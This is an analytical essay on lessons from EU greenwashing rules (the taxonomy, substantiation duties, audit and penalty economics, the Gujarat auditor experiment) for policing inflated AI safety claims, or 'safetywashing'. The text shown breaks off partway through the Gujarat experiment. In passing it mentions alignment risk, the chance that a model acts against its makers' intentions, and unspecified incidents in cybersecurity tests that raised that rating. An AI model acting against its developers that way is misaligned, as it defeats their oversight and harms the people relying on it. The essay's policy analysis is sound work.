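# Lessons from greenwashing regulation for defining and policing AI safety claims

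## Inflated safety claims and the comparison with greenwashing

Greenwashing is misleading people about the environmental merit of a product, company or investment through falsehood, vagueness or omission. The New York environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the term in a 1986 essay about hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. Reusing towels cut the hotels' laundry bills, but the hotels did little else to save energy. Safetywashing similarly means misleading people about how safe an AI system is, or about how much a company's work contributes to safety.

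AI companies now routinely make safety claims to sell their products. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced its newest models on 9 November. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), has a passage on "Safety and alignment" alongside passages on coding, speed and price. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Customers, investors and governments can check few of the claims in such passages. Environmental claims were similarly hard for them to check, and governments eventually passed laws about those claims.

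European financial regulators define greenwashing broadly. The *Final Report on Greenwashing* (2024) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) applies the term to statements and actions that "do not clearly and fairly reflect the underlying sustainability profile" of a company or a financial product. The regulators do not require intent, negligence or careless checking to call a statement greenwashing, though any of these may make the offence worse.

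Green claims can mislead without being false. The consultancy TerraChoice sorted misleading green claims into seven "sins", and only one of them, "fibbing", consists of simply false claims. Others include vague claims, claims without proof, and true claims that distract from a larger harm. By 2010 TerraChoice had found at least one sin in about 95% of American consumer products sold as green. A definition this broad does not help shoppers choose between products, because it covers nearly all of them.

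### Where the word came from

The term "safetywashing" entered wide use among AI safety researchers through *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post published on 1 July 2022 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI. Scholl began with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. According to Scholl, Chevron spends little on maintaining the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl cautioned that these figures seemed to come from a book hostile to Chevron and might be misleading.

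The example is useful because the preserve is real. Scholl acknowledged that greenwashing often does some good, and guessed that even the hotel towel signs have a mildly positive effect. Greenwashing deceives by presenting a small good deed as if it represented a company's whole record. Scholl expected the same in AI, because as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would gain by presenting their projects as helpful to it. One reader replied that people in AI ethics had already used the word in 2018, mostly on Twitter. Scholl had searched for it before publishing and found little.

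Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, made a similar argument six months later on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to Vaintrob, a company could safety-wash by choosing whichever idea of safety suits it, or by talking about "safety" when it means that a chatbot is polite and unbiased. It could also set up a safety team, show the team to journalists and give it no power. One harm Vaintrob listed is that a company has less reason to pay for actual safety work if it can get the public's approval for the label alone.

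### AI washing and honest error

AI washing differs from safetywashing in that the company overstates how much AI a product uses or what the AI can do. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, gives the example of a workflow that runs on fixed rules but is sold as "AI-powered". That seller exaggerates the power of the technology, whereas a safetywashing developer may describe its model's power accurately and mislead people only about the danger. Elsayed's typology of AI washing also includes companies that publish an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it, which is closer to safetywashing.

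Honest error is harder to separate out, particularly if a company can mislead without intending to. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report of more than 300 pages on its tests of the new models, was published on 9 June with two errors. Its summary gave alignment risk, roughly the risk that the model itself acts against its makers' intentions, as "low", while the full assessment gave it as "very low". The *System Card* also described a change in the grading of BenchCAD, a test of ability, that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the tests behind the published scores. The first error made the model look more dangerous than Anthropic believed it to be, which a company is unlikely to do on purpose, and Anthropic publicly corrected both errors on 25 June.

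In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, raised the alignment risk rating to "low rather than very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had left the company less certain. The change rested on new evidence and does not make the June rating deceptive. But an outsider with only the two documents cannot tell whether "very low" was a reasonable conclusion from what Anthropic knew in June. Consumer law addresses this problem by requiring substantiation, which means that a company must hold adequate evidence for a claim before making it. An investigator can then examine the company's files without having to establish its motives.

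### Five kinds of safety claim

The evidence a company should hold depends on what it has claimed. Public statements about AI safety fall into roughly five kinds, and different facts would make each kind false. Anthropic publishes enough to illustrate four of them, but this is no reason to think its claims are less truthful than those of companies that publish less.

Some safety claims describe a property of a model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, for example, it described the model as one "that we've made safe for general use". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) attributes this safety to added safeguards, which have a weaker model answer in Fable's place on some topics, including cybersecurity. The claim would be false if ordinary users could readily get the dangerous help that the safeguards exist to block, or if the model did serious harm without anyone asking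 it to. One successful break would not refute it, because Anthropic's June system card called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It is hard to say what would refute the claim without a stated threshold for "readily" or "serious".

Some safety claims describe a process the developer followed. In September Anthropic reported that it had run most of its evaluations in-house and had also engaged outside evaluators to test different versions of the model. This claim would be false if no outsiders had tested the model, and misleading if they had tested only versions that behaved differently from the one on sale or had reported too late to affect the launch. Such claims concern past events that leave contracts, logs and emails, so an auditor with access to these records could check them. However, a developer can follow the process it describes and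 still miss a dangerous fault.

Some safety claims cite an activity or an amount spent. Scholl's example from 2022 was a new company that wanted to train AI models to operate every API in the world (an API is the interface through which one program controls another). The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the argument, the work would collect feedback about what people want, and people often want AI systems that can act in the physical world. Nobody doubted that the company was doing the work, but Scholl doubted that it counted as safety work at all and guessed, from the company's website alone, that it did more harm than good.

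A company's claim about its safety work can mislead because the company may not have done the work or because the work may not make AI safer. The second problem can arise through capability spillover, which is the amount by which work done for safety also makes a model more powerful. A company can also mislead by truthfully stating its safety budget without mentioning that it spends far more on advertising. Around the first Earth Day, in 1970, American public utilities spent an estimated $300 million advertising themselves as clean and green, eight times what they spent on research into reducing pollution.

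Some AI safety claims are promises about future conduct. Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set rules for testing their models and for what they will do if a model proves dangerous. In its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to testing its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the findings. Anthropic would break this promise if it stopped testing or withheld the findings, but that would not prove the promise was false when made. To prove that, an accuser would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise or had no realistic means of doing so.

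In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers". One rival model that behaved better in the same tests would make this false. A fair choice of tests might also reverse the ranking, in which case the claim would be true of the tests Anthropic used but misleading about the models. Companies usually support comparisons with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, but how well benchmarks measure safety is disputed. Developers also don't always test rival models themselves. Anthropic notes that the figures for other companies' models in its system card generally come from those companies or from public leaderboards.

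### The four tools used against greenwashing

Governments have used four main tools against misleading green claims: definition, disclosure, verification and penalties. Legal definitions fix what a word covers. The most ambitious is the EU taxonomy, an official list of activities that count as green. Disclosure rules require companies to publish certain facts, whether or not they are favorable.

Verification means that someone other than the company checks its claims. Under an EU directive that has applied since 27 September 2026, a seller may display a private sustainability label only if an independent body monitors compliance with the label's rules. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) on the directive adds that this body must be a separate legal entity from the scheme's owner. ESG ratings are a looser check. An agency scores a company on its environmental, social and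 governance record, and may give it credit for disclosing information as well as for managing its risks.

Penalties range from fines to orders to withdraw an advertisement, and they depend on the other tools. ESMA surveyed national financial regulators and found that they had detected few cases of greenwashing and made few formal enforcement decisions in the year to August 2023. The regulators were short of staff, expertise and good data, and mostly preferred to guide companies through new rules before punishing them. They also struggled to prove breaches of rules whose terms were unclear. The low number of cases may partly reflect early success in prevention, as ESMA suggests, but regulators that cannot find greenwashing would also report few cases.

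AI researchers were arguing about one of these tools, disclosure, within days of Scholl's post. Dan Hendrycks replied that his group had designed a questionnaire for researchers who say their papers reduce catastrophic risk from AI. They would have to explain how, and give evidence that they were not merely making AI more capable. Another reader compared it with the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline, and predicted that it would increase safetywashing, since almost any AI paper can be said to help at some level of abstraction. A colleague of Hendrycks answered that people exploit vagueness more easily than specific questions, and that a written answer at least gives critics something definite to attack. The colleague would have asked only researchers who claim to work on safety or want safety funding to fill in the form.

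### Whether safety can be measured

The main objection to the comparison came from a reader of Vaintrob's post. The reader argued that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions or how it treats its animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. The term "safety-washing" might then be used to attack anyone with a different view of the problem. The reader had in mind a researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction flimsy, and works instead on preventing harm from existing systems. Such a researcher is making AI safer but could still be accused of safety-washing.

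Vaintrob accepted the danger of a bludgeon but doubted that people know the right approach to the climate or to humane farming as well as the reader implied. Much evidence supports that doubt. When the European Commission proposed new rules, it cited a 2020 study in which 53.3% of the environmental claims examined were vague, misleading or unfounded, and 40% had no substantiation. In the Commission's *Screening of websites for ‘greenwashing'* (2021), national authorities had reason to believe that 42% of online green claims were exaggerated, false or deceptive, though these were suspicions and not court findings. Many of the claims that consumer authorities deal with, such as "eco-friendly" or "nature's friend", are far removed from a measured quantity of carbon.

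The EU regulates such words without defining them. Under the directive now in force, a seller who prints only "climate-friendly packaging", to use the European Commission's example, must show recognised excellent environmental performance, for instance by holding an official ecolabel. The ban on generic claims does not apply to the Commission's more specific example, "100% of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources", though the seller still needs evidence. Even carbon accounting needed a similar rule, and sellers may no longer call a product carbon-neutral based on offsets, which are emission cuts they pay for elsewhere.

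A similar rule for AI would push developers from claims like "safe for general use" towards statements that someone could check, though these might not be the right ones. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the safeguards trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. An auditor could confirm this figure from the company's logs, but it measures how often the safeguards interrupt people, not how often they let something dangerous through. The ecolabel route would also be difficult for AI, because it relies on criteria that officials and experts have already written for goods such as textiles, paper and cleaning products, and AI safety has no accepted equivalent.

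The objection is also stronger against some kinds of claim than others. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test, spent a sum or kept a promise without a theory of safe AI. But the auditor needs an agreed measure to judge whether a model is safe, or safer than a rival's, and an agreed list to judge whether a line of research counts as safety work. Environmental regulators once had neither, but they later wrote both, and these have been in use long enough for researchers to study the results.

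## How the European Union wrote a legal definition of green activity

The European Parliament and national ministers passed *Regulation (EU) 2020/852* (2020), or the Taxonomy Regulation, in June 2020. It is the basis for the European Union's official list of green activities. A few member states already had green labels for investment funds, but each label used its own classification. A fund manager selling across borders might have to satisfy several definitions of green, and investors could not easily compare funds. Legislators wanted a single definition, partly to make cross-border investment easier and partly to prevent greenwashing, which they understood narrowly as gaining an unfair competitive advantage by marketing a financial product as environmentally friendly when it falls short of basic environmental standards.

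The definition applies to economic activities, such as making cement or leasing cars, not to whole companies. A company reports what share of its business qualifies. Even if Chevron's butterfly preserve qualified, it would appear in a taxonomy report as a tiny fraction of the company's spending.

### Six objectives and four tests

The regulation sets six environmental objectives. Two are climate mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air, and climate adaptation, which means coping with a changed climate. The other four are protecting water and seas, moving to a circular economy (one that keeps materials in use for as long as possible), controlling pollution, and protecting biodiversity.

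To count as green, an activity must contribute substantially to at least one objective. For climate change mitigation, accepted contributions include generating renewable energy, improving energy efficiency and restoring forests. The activity must also do no significant harm to any of the objectives, so a hydroelectric dam that helps the climate but ruins a river fails. Companies have to consider the activity itself and how its products are made, used and disposed of.

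The third test, which the regulation calls "minimum safeguards", requires a company to have procedures for following international guidelines on human rights and labour rights. Even a solar park fails if its owner has no such procedures.

Finally, the activity must meet technical screening criteria, which are detailed rules for each activity on the list. The contribution and harm tests are hard to apply without them. For instance, an activity harms climate mitigation under the regulation if it leads to "significant greenhouse gas emissions", but the regulation doesn't set a figure for "significant". Legislators left the figures to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and told it to make the criteria quantitative "to the extent possible", base them on conclusive scientific evidence and make compliance easy to verify.

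Some activities qualify even though they are not obviously green. An enabling activity, such as making wind turbines, directly helps other activities make a substantial contribution. It must have a substantial positive environmental effect over its life cycle and must not commit anyone to long-lived assets that undermine environmental goals.

A transitional activity, such as cement-making, still pollutes but has no technologically and economically feasible low-carbon alternative. Its emissions must match the best performance in the industry, and it must not hold back cleaner alternatives or lock in carbon-intensive equipment. The Commission must review the criteria for these activities at least every three years, because the best available performance should improve.

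### The criteria for electricity and cars

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2139* (European Commission, 2021) sets the climate criteria. A delegated regulation is a set of detailed rules that legislators authorise the Commission to make. This one limits life-cycle emissions from several ways of generating electricity, including geothermal power, to 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. "Equivalent" means that the calculation converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Solar and wind power count as making a substantial contribution without this calculation.

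The limit on exhaust emissions from passenger cars was 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre until the end of 2025, and has been zero since then. Many plug-in hybrids could meet the old limit, but ordinary petrol cars could not. In practice, only battery-electric and hydrogen cars meet the new one.

An electric car can still fail the harm test, because the criteria also cover how much of the vehicle can be recycled and how noisy its tyres are. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/73* (2026) makes clear that a company may not report an activity as environmentally sustainable if it cannot show that the activity meets every harm criterion. Missing paperwork therefore has the same effect as actual harm, so a low score may partly reflect poor records.

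### Eligible and aligned

Companies report one figure for eligible activities and another for aligned activities, and the two are easy to confuse. An activity is eligible if it is on the EU list, and aligned if it also passes every test.

A company with a turnover of €100 million might earn €60 million from advertising work, which is not on the list, and €40 million from leasing cars, which is. If €30 million of the leasing income comes from petrol cars and €10 million from electric cars that pass every test, the company's turnover is 40% eligible and 10% aligned.

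The company could truthfully advertise that 40% of its revenue comes from activities in the EU's green taxonomy. Most readers would conclude that 40% of the business is green, but the real figure is 10%, and the other 30% comes from petrol cars. A company that leased only petrol cars could call itself 100% eligible, even though its aligned share would be zero.

The eligible figure helps a reader see why an aligned share is low. In this example, a quarter of the eligible turnover passes the tests, and the 60% of turnover that is not eligible has no criteria to pass. But the eligible figure can mislead when a company quotes it alone. The official reporting template puts the two figures side by side, but it applies to the annual report and not to the company's advertisements.

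Companies calculate the same shares for their spending. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lasting assets, such as vehicles and buildings. Operating expenditure here covers only a limited set of running costs, including maintenance and research. Suppose the company spends €20 million on assets in the year, with €4 million going on advertising equipment, €4 million on petrol cars and €12 million on electric cars. It also spends €5 million on maintenance, including €4 million on leased cars, of which €0.5 million is for the electric ones.

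| | Total | Eligible | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | €100 million | 40% | 10% |
| Capital expenditure | €20 million | 80% | 60% |
| Operating expenditure | €5 million | 80% | 10% |

This company still earns most of its leasing income from petrol cars. The capital figure shows investors that the company is mainly buying electric ones, which turnover cannot show. Capital spending can also count as aligned if it is part of a published plan to bring an activity up to the criteria, normally within five years, so part of the figure may reflect an intention to meet the criteria. The company can now choose from four accurate percentages (10%, 40%, 60% and 80%), so a reader who sees only one needs to know what it measures.

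### How the Commission made the criteria

An expert group that advised the Commission between 2016 and 2018 proposed an official list. A second group, the Technical Expert Group on Sustainable Finance, drafted the first criteria from 2018 to 2020. It had 35 members, from business lobbies to environmental organisations. A permanent advisory body, the Platform on Sustainable Finance, took over in October 2020. By law the Platform must include EU agencies, businesses, campaigners and academics, and the Commission must check its members for conflicts of interest.

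These groups only advise the Commission, which makes the decision after also consulting experts from the member states. Parliament and the national ministers then have four months, or six if they ask for an extension, to reject the Commission's text, but they cannot amend it. This procedure makes the criteria quicker to update than an ordinary law, but it leaves a great deal for the Commission to decide, including questions that many politicians regard as too important for a technical annex.

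The work took longer than legislators had planned. They gave the European Commission until the end of 2020 to adopt the climate criteria and until the end of 2021 to adopt those for the other four objectives. The Commission adopted the climate criteria in June 2021, about five months late, and the rest in June 2023, about eighteen months late. According to the Commission's timeline, the last of the criteria began to apply in January 2024, almost six years after the action plan that called for a common classification.

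### Gas and nuclear power

The regulation bars power stations that burn solid fossil fuels, such as coal, from counting as green. Legislators did not decide whether gas and nuclear power could count, and the Commission omitted both from its first climate criteria.

Experts disagreed about nuclear power. The Technical Expert Group accepted that it could help limit climate change, but could not conclude that it did no significant harm, and recommended leaving it out for the time being. The Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, concluded in 2021 that the harm would stay within acceptable levels under existing rules. A scientific committee on health and environmental risks then criticised how the Centre had applied the harm test. In January 2022 the Platform on Sustainable Finance advised against including nuclear power and recommended accepting gas only below a fixed emissions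 limit.

In 2022 the Commission included certain gas and nuclear activities anyway, classing them as transitional, despite protests from campaigners and, as SpaceDaily reported, internal dissent. Under its conditions, a new nuclear plant needs a construction permit by 2045, and its country must have a plan to open a disposal site for high-level radioactive waste by 2050. The Platform had objected that a plant that received its permit in 2045 might open too late to help the EU become climate-neutral by 2050.

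A gas-fired power station can qualify under the ordinary limit of 100 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour, which is very hard to meet without capturing the carbon. A station that gets its permit by the end of 2030 can instead emit up to 270 grams per kilowatt-hour directly, or an average of 550 kilograms a year for each kilowatt of capacity over 20 years. The annual limit lets a station emit more per kilowatt-hour if it runs less. For example, a station that emits 350 grams per kilowatt-hour could run for about 1,570 hours a year (550 ÷ 0.35), or 18% of the time. Among other conditions, a station using either looser limit must replace a plant that burns coal or another solid or liquid fossil fuel, and must switch entirely to renewable or low-carbon gases by the end of 2035.

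Austria, which opposes nuclear power, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2022 rules. Luxembourg supported Austria, and nine countries, including France, Poland and Finland, supported the Commission. The court dismissed the case on 10 September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), gives the main reasons. The Commission was entitled to take the view that nuclear power has almost no greenhouse gas emissions, and that renewables and other low-carbon sources cannot yet meet demand continuously and reliably. It did not have to require more protection against accidents and waste than existing law provides. The judges found Austria's arguments about droughts and climate hazards too speculative.

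The court also held that the Commission did not have to take uranium mining and processing into account, because it had not done so for comparable stages of other energy activities. This treats energy activities consistently, but it narrows the instruction to consider a whole life cycle. The court decided that the Commission had stayed within the powers that legislators gave it, and did not itself decide that gas or nuclear power is green.

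Austria announced an appeal in November 2025, according to Vindobona's *Austria Appeals Against Taxonomy Ruling in Dispute over “Green” Nuclear Power* (2025). Vienna.at reported that the country's environment minister, Norbert Totschnig, called classifying nuclear power as sustainable "a misguided path". The appeal goes to the Court of Justice, which can consider only points of law and does not appear to have ruled yet.

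### The simplification of 2025 and 2026

While the court was considering gas and nuclear power, the Commission was cutting back the reporting rules. Companies had complained about the cost, and an official report on European competitiveness had called the sustainability reporting framework a major source of regulatory burden.

The largest change narrowed who must report. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), adopted in February, limits mandatory sustainability reporting to companies with more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees. The same thresholds apply to taxonomy reporting, as the law firm CMS explains in *Final adoption of Omnibus I Directive simplifying CSRD and CSDDD*. The earlier rules covered large companies that met any two of three conditions, which the Belgian law firm Eubelius lists as a balance sheet of €25 million, a turnover of €50 million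 and 250 employees. The leasing company in the example above, with its €100 million turnover, could well have come under the old rules, but under the new ones its reporting is voluntary.

The directive also weakens future checks on the reports. The EU had planned to move from limited assurance, where an auditor says only that it found nothing suspicious, to reasonable assurance, the stricter standard that auditors apply to financial accounts. To keep audit costs down, legislators dropped the requirement to adopt standards for reasonable assurance. They also postponed the deadline for adopting limited assurance standards to July 2027.

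Since January 2026, companies that still report have not had to assess activities that together make up less than 10% of turnover, and a separate 10% allowance applies to capital expenditure. They can also skip the assessment of operating expenditure if it is not material to their business model, but they must publish the total and explain why it is immaterial.

A leasing company ten times the size of the one above, with a turnover of €1 billion, could leave almost €100 million unassessed, nearly as much as its aligned turnover. If it could also exclude that sum from its total turnover, its aligned share would rise from 10% to about 11% with no change in the business. To prevent this, the Commission requires companies to keep unassessed activities in the total. They must also show these activities in a separate column and name their sectors, so that they cannot hide a harmful activity among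 them.

Banks, insurers and other financial firms received a broader exemption. Until the end of 2027, they may skip the detailed templates if they publish a standard statement that they claim no environmentally sustainable activities under the taxonomy. The German chamber of auditors, WPK (2026), puts the reduction in reported data points at about 64% for non-financial companies and 89% for financial ones.

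The Commission also removed a harm criterion that companies had struggled to apply. It had required them to check all their products for a very large number of hazardous substances, although suppliers had no legal duty to disclose some of those substances in the components they sold. The criterion made sense as environmental policy, but a company could fail it because its suppliers had not given it the information. The simplification did not change the tests for a substantial contribution to climate goals, including the limits for electricity and cars. In March 2026 the Commission asked for feedback on the climate and environmental criteria.

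### What the taxonomy leaves alone

The taxonomy covers large companies' reports, financial products, and public rules or labels for green funds and bonds. It does not forbid anyone from calling an unlisted activity green. If a shampoo maker prints "eco-friendly" on a bottle, consumer law applies instead.

A fund manager may promote a fund's environmental characteristics even when few or none of its investments are aligned with the EU criteria. The manager must disclose the aligned percentage and state that the remaining investments do not take those criteria into account. Funds that make no environmental claim carry a similar statement. The regulation requires member states to set penalties for breaking these rules on financial products, but it has no equivalent clause for companies that miscalculate their own aligned share.

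Leaving an activity off the list does not make it harmful. The Commission gives priority to activities that could contribute most to the environmental objectives, so it has set no criteria for much ordinary work, such as cutting hair. An eligible activity that fails the tests may also be harmless, because it may just contribute too little or lack the right evidence. The taxonomy has no category for harmful activities, though legislators asked for regular reviews of whether to add one. The present figures cannot distinguish a company that does nothing in particular for the environment from one that damages it, because both can report an aligned share of zero.

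### Which parts need a physical measurement

The limits for electricity and cars work because engineers can measure carbon dioxide in grams, a unit that means the same thing in a power station as in a car. Two competent assessors who follow the same method should reach similar figures. But the figures depend on the method. A car's figure comes from an official laboratory test, and a plug-in hybrid whose owner rarely charges it will emit much more on the road than in the test.

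Regulators also have to decide where to put the limit, and they can't do that by measurement alone. Everyone in the gas dispute accepted that officials could measure a power station's emissions, but they disagreed about whether 270 grams could count as green temporarily, during a move to something cleaner. The answer depends on forecasts about energy supply and on how much delay people will accept.

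Other parts of the taxonomy need no physical unit. The list of activities consists of descriptions, and the eligible and aligned shares are calculated from a company's accounts. Anyone writing a similar list for AI safety could copy these parts fairly easily, but without tests for the listed activities, a company could report its eligible share but not its aligned share.

The same difficulty arises in several environmental tests, so the regulation allows qualitative criteria where numbers are impossible. An assessor has to judge whether an activity is "significantly detrimental" to an ecosystem, or whether a new gas plant will hold back cleaner alternatives. The human rights safeguards are easier to check because they require procedures, which an auditor can read, but a company with excellent written procedures can still treat its workers badly.

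## What models and experiments say about audits, penalties and labels

A definition such as the EU taxonomy settles what a company may report as green, but the company's reason to be truthful has to come from buyers, auditors or regulators. Economists have studied all three with mathematical models and experiments. An experiment can isolate the effect of a rule because researchers choose at random who has to follow it.

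### Qualities that buyers cannot check

A shopper can judge clothes before paying for them and wine after drinking it, but some goods have qualities that the buyer cannot judge even after use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) named these credence goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) points out that economists use the term for two different problems. The first is that the buyer doesn't know what they need. For example, a driver can tell whether a repaired car runs, but not whether it needed the new part. The second is that the buyer knows what they want but never finds out whether they got it, as when a household pays extra for low-emission electricity.

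Most green claims resemble the electricity example. AI safety has some of both problems, because a company that buys an AI model may not know how much protection it needs, and may not find out how much it bought until something goes wrong.

Honest sellers struggle when buyers can't tell genuine labels from false ones. Suppose a bottle of shampoo costs €6 to make cleanly and €5 to make the ordinary way, and buyers would pay €7 for a clean bottle and €5.50 for an ordinary one. If half the bottles marked "clean" are genuine and buyers know this, they will pay about €6.25 for any of them. An honest maker then earns 25 cents a bottle, while a cheat earns €1.25. Once fewer than a third of the bottles are genuine, the price falls below €6 and the honest maker loses money on every sale.

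In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) model competitive markets where customers lack the expertise to judge a service. They find no fraud-free equilibrium, meaning no stable state in which every supplier is honest. In the model in Feddersen and Gilligan's *Saints and Markets* (2001), however, information from a campaign group can sustain a market in which some firms actually behave better, although buyers never observe the difference themselves.

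Dulleck and colleagues tested possible remedies in a laboratory with 936 participants. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, but only the seller knew which. The seller decided what to supply and what to charge. A liability rule required the seller to supply a treatment good enough for the buyer's problem. A verifiability rule let the buyer see which treatment the seller had supplied, so the seller could not bill for the expensive one after giving the cheap one.

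In theory, either rule should have made the market work. With neither, participants achieved 18% of the possible gains from trade. The share was 84% with liability alone and 16% with verifiability alone. Under verifiability, sellers still gave the cheap treatment to 60% of the buyers who needed the expensive one. Competition lowered prices, but without either rule the market stayed just as inefficient.

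Dulleck and colleagues modelled expert services such as car repair, not green claims, but their result is a reason for caution about relying on disclosure. A buyer who can see exactly which safety tests a developer ran still does not know whether those tests were enough. The experiment also overstates how well liability works, because its rules made it impossible for sellers to provide inadequate service. Outside a laboratory, a seller can break the rules and hope to escape punishment.

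### When a false claim pays

A company that cares only about money will make a false claim when the gain exceeds the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) treat that chance as the probability that someone audits the company, discovers the deception and succeeds in punishing it.

Suppose a false claim would bring in €10 million, and the penalty, including lost customers, is €40 million. The regulator examines half of all such claims, spots the problem in 80% of the false ones it examines, and can prove its case in 75% of those. The chance of punishment is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 30%. The expected penalty is therefore €12 million, which is more than the claim would bring in.

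Now suppose the company chooses a vaguer phrase, such as "planet-friendly", and the regulator can prove only 25% of its cases because the phrase has no agreed meaning. The chance of punishment falls to 10% and the expected penalty to €4 million, so the claim is very profitable. Hiring more inspectors would not be enough, because the expected penalty would be only €8 million even if the regulator examined every claim. To deter the company, the regulator would have to raise the penalty above €100 million or make the cases easier to prove.

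A legal definition and a duty to substantiate claims both make cases easier to prove. Under such a duty, the regulator has to show only that the evidence was missing. This reasoning may partly explain ESMA's finding that national regulators reported few cases and complained of unclear terms. But it assumes that companies can estimate their chances of being caught, and marketing departments may not try to.

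### Why penalties can make companies say less

A company can also mislead people by reporting only its successes. Lyon and Maxwell give the example of an American government programme that let electricity companies report cuts in greenhouse gases project by project. Participants reported cuts between 1995 and 2003 while their emissions rose.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company has two activities, and each turns out either clean or dirty. The manager may or may not learn the results before reporting to investors, and can withhold a result but not invent one. A campaign group investigates any company that reports one clean activity and nothing about the other. If the group finds that the manager hid a dirty result, it punishes the company, for instance with a boycott. A company that reports nothing faces no penalty.

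The manager who faces the hard choice knows of one clean activity and one dirty one. Suppose a clean activity adds €10 million to the company's market value, a dirty one adds nothing, and investors know that each activity has a 70% chance of being clean. The table applies the model's formulas to three situations. The first column of values subtracts the expected penalty.

| Situation | Report only the clean activity | Say nothing | Report both |
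|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty €4 million; manager learns 50% of results | €11.4 million | €10.8 million | €10 million |
| Expected penalty €12 million; manager learns 50% of results | €5.0 million | €10.6 million | €10 million |
| Expected penalty €12 million; manager learns 90% of results | €5.0 million | €3.8 million | €10 million |

With the weak penalty, the manager greenwashes. The strong penalty stops this, but the manager then says nothing instead of reporting both results. Investors expect the company to be fairly clean and think the manager may have no news, so they value a silent company more highly than one that admits a failure. If the manager learns 90% of results, investors take silence as a sign of bad news, and the manager does best by disclosing everything.

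In the model, *r* is the chance that an activity is clean and *θ* is the chance that the manager knows the result. Once penalties are high enough to stop greenwashing altogether, a company with mixed results says nothing if *r* is greater than 1/(2 − *θ*), and otherwise reports everything. That threshold is 67% if managers learn half their results and 91% if they learn 90%.

The silent companies are therefore relatively clean ones that know too little about their own performance, which Lyon and Maxwell call "uninformed greens". Dirtier companies that keep good records disclose more, because investors already expect bad news from them and an admission does them little harm. This is a theory of greenhushing, or saying less about real environmental efforts for fear of legal or public attack.

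Lyon and Maxwell's remedy is to encourage companies to install environmental management systems, which track a company's environmental impacts. In their model, no company would choose to install one, because a company that has one finds it harder to explain staying silent about its impacts.

Some evidence fits the model. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, major oil companies doubled, on average, the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues. Lyon and Maxwell attribute this to closer scrutiny of a risky industry, though the companies may also have wanted to reassure shareholders about spills.

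The model may understate greenhushing, because its campaigners punish only companies that hid something. A real company might also keep quiet for fear of a mistaken accusation.

### Rewarding what can be measured

Even accurate audits and well-judged penalties can do harm if they cover only part of a job. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled workers who divide their time between several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. A bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the others when the tasks compete for the same hours, so the employer may do better to pay no bonus. The model can therefore explain why some jobs pay fixed wages even when good, objective measures of output exist.

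Suppose an AI company has ten safety researchers. Five work on raising its score on a published safety benchmark, and five look for dangers that no existing test covers. If customers or regulators start to reward the score, managers have a reason to move researchers from the second group to the first. The score will rise, but the model may become more dangerous if those researchers would have found something serious.

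The harm tests in the EU taxonomy partly address this problem, since a carmaker cannot qualify on exhaust emissions alone. But they work only for harms officials have already thought of. The problem is also milder when the measured and unmeasured work help each other. For example, a benchmark might expose a fault that leads researchers to a new kind of danger.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The most direct evidence on auditors comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

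The system's rules required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and to be recertified every two years, and barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

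In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report on a different system that they tested with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system, and the other 240 kept the old one.

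The new system had four parts. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

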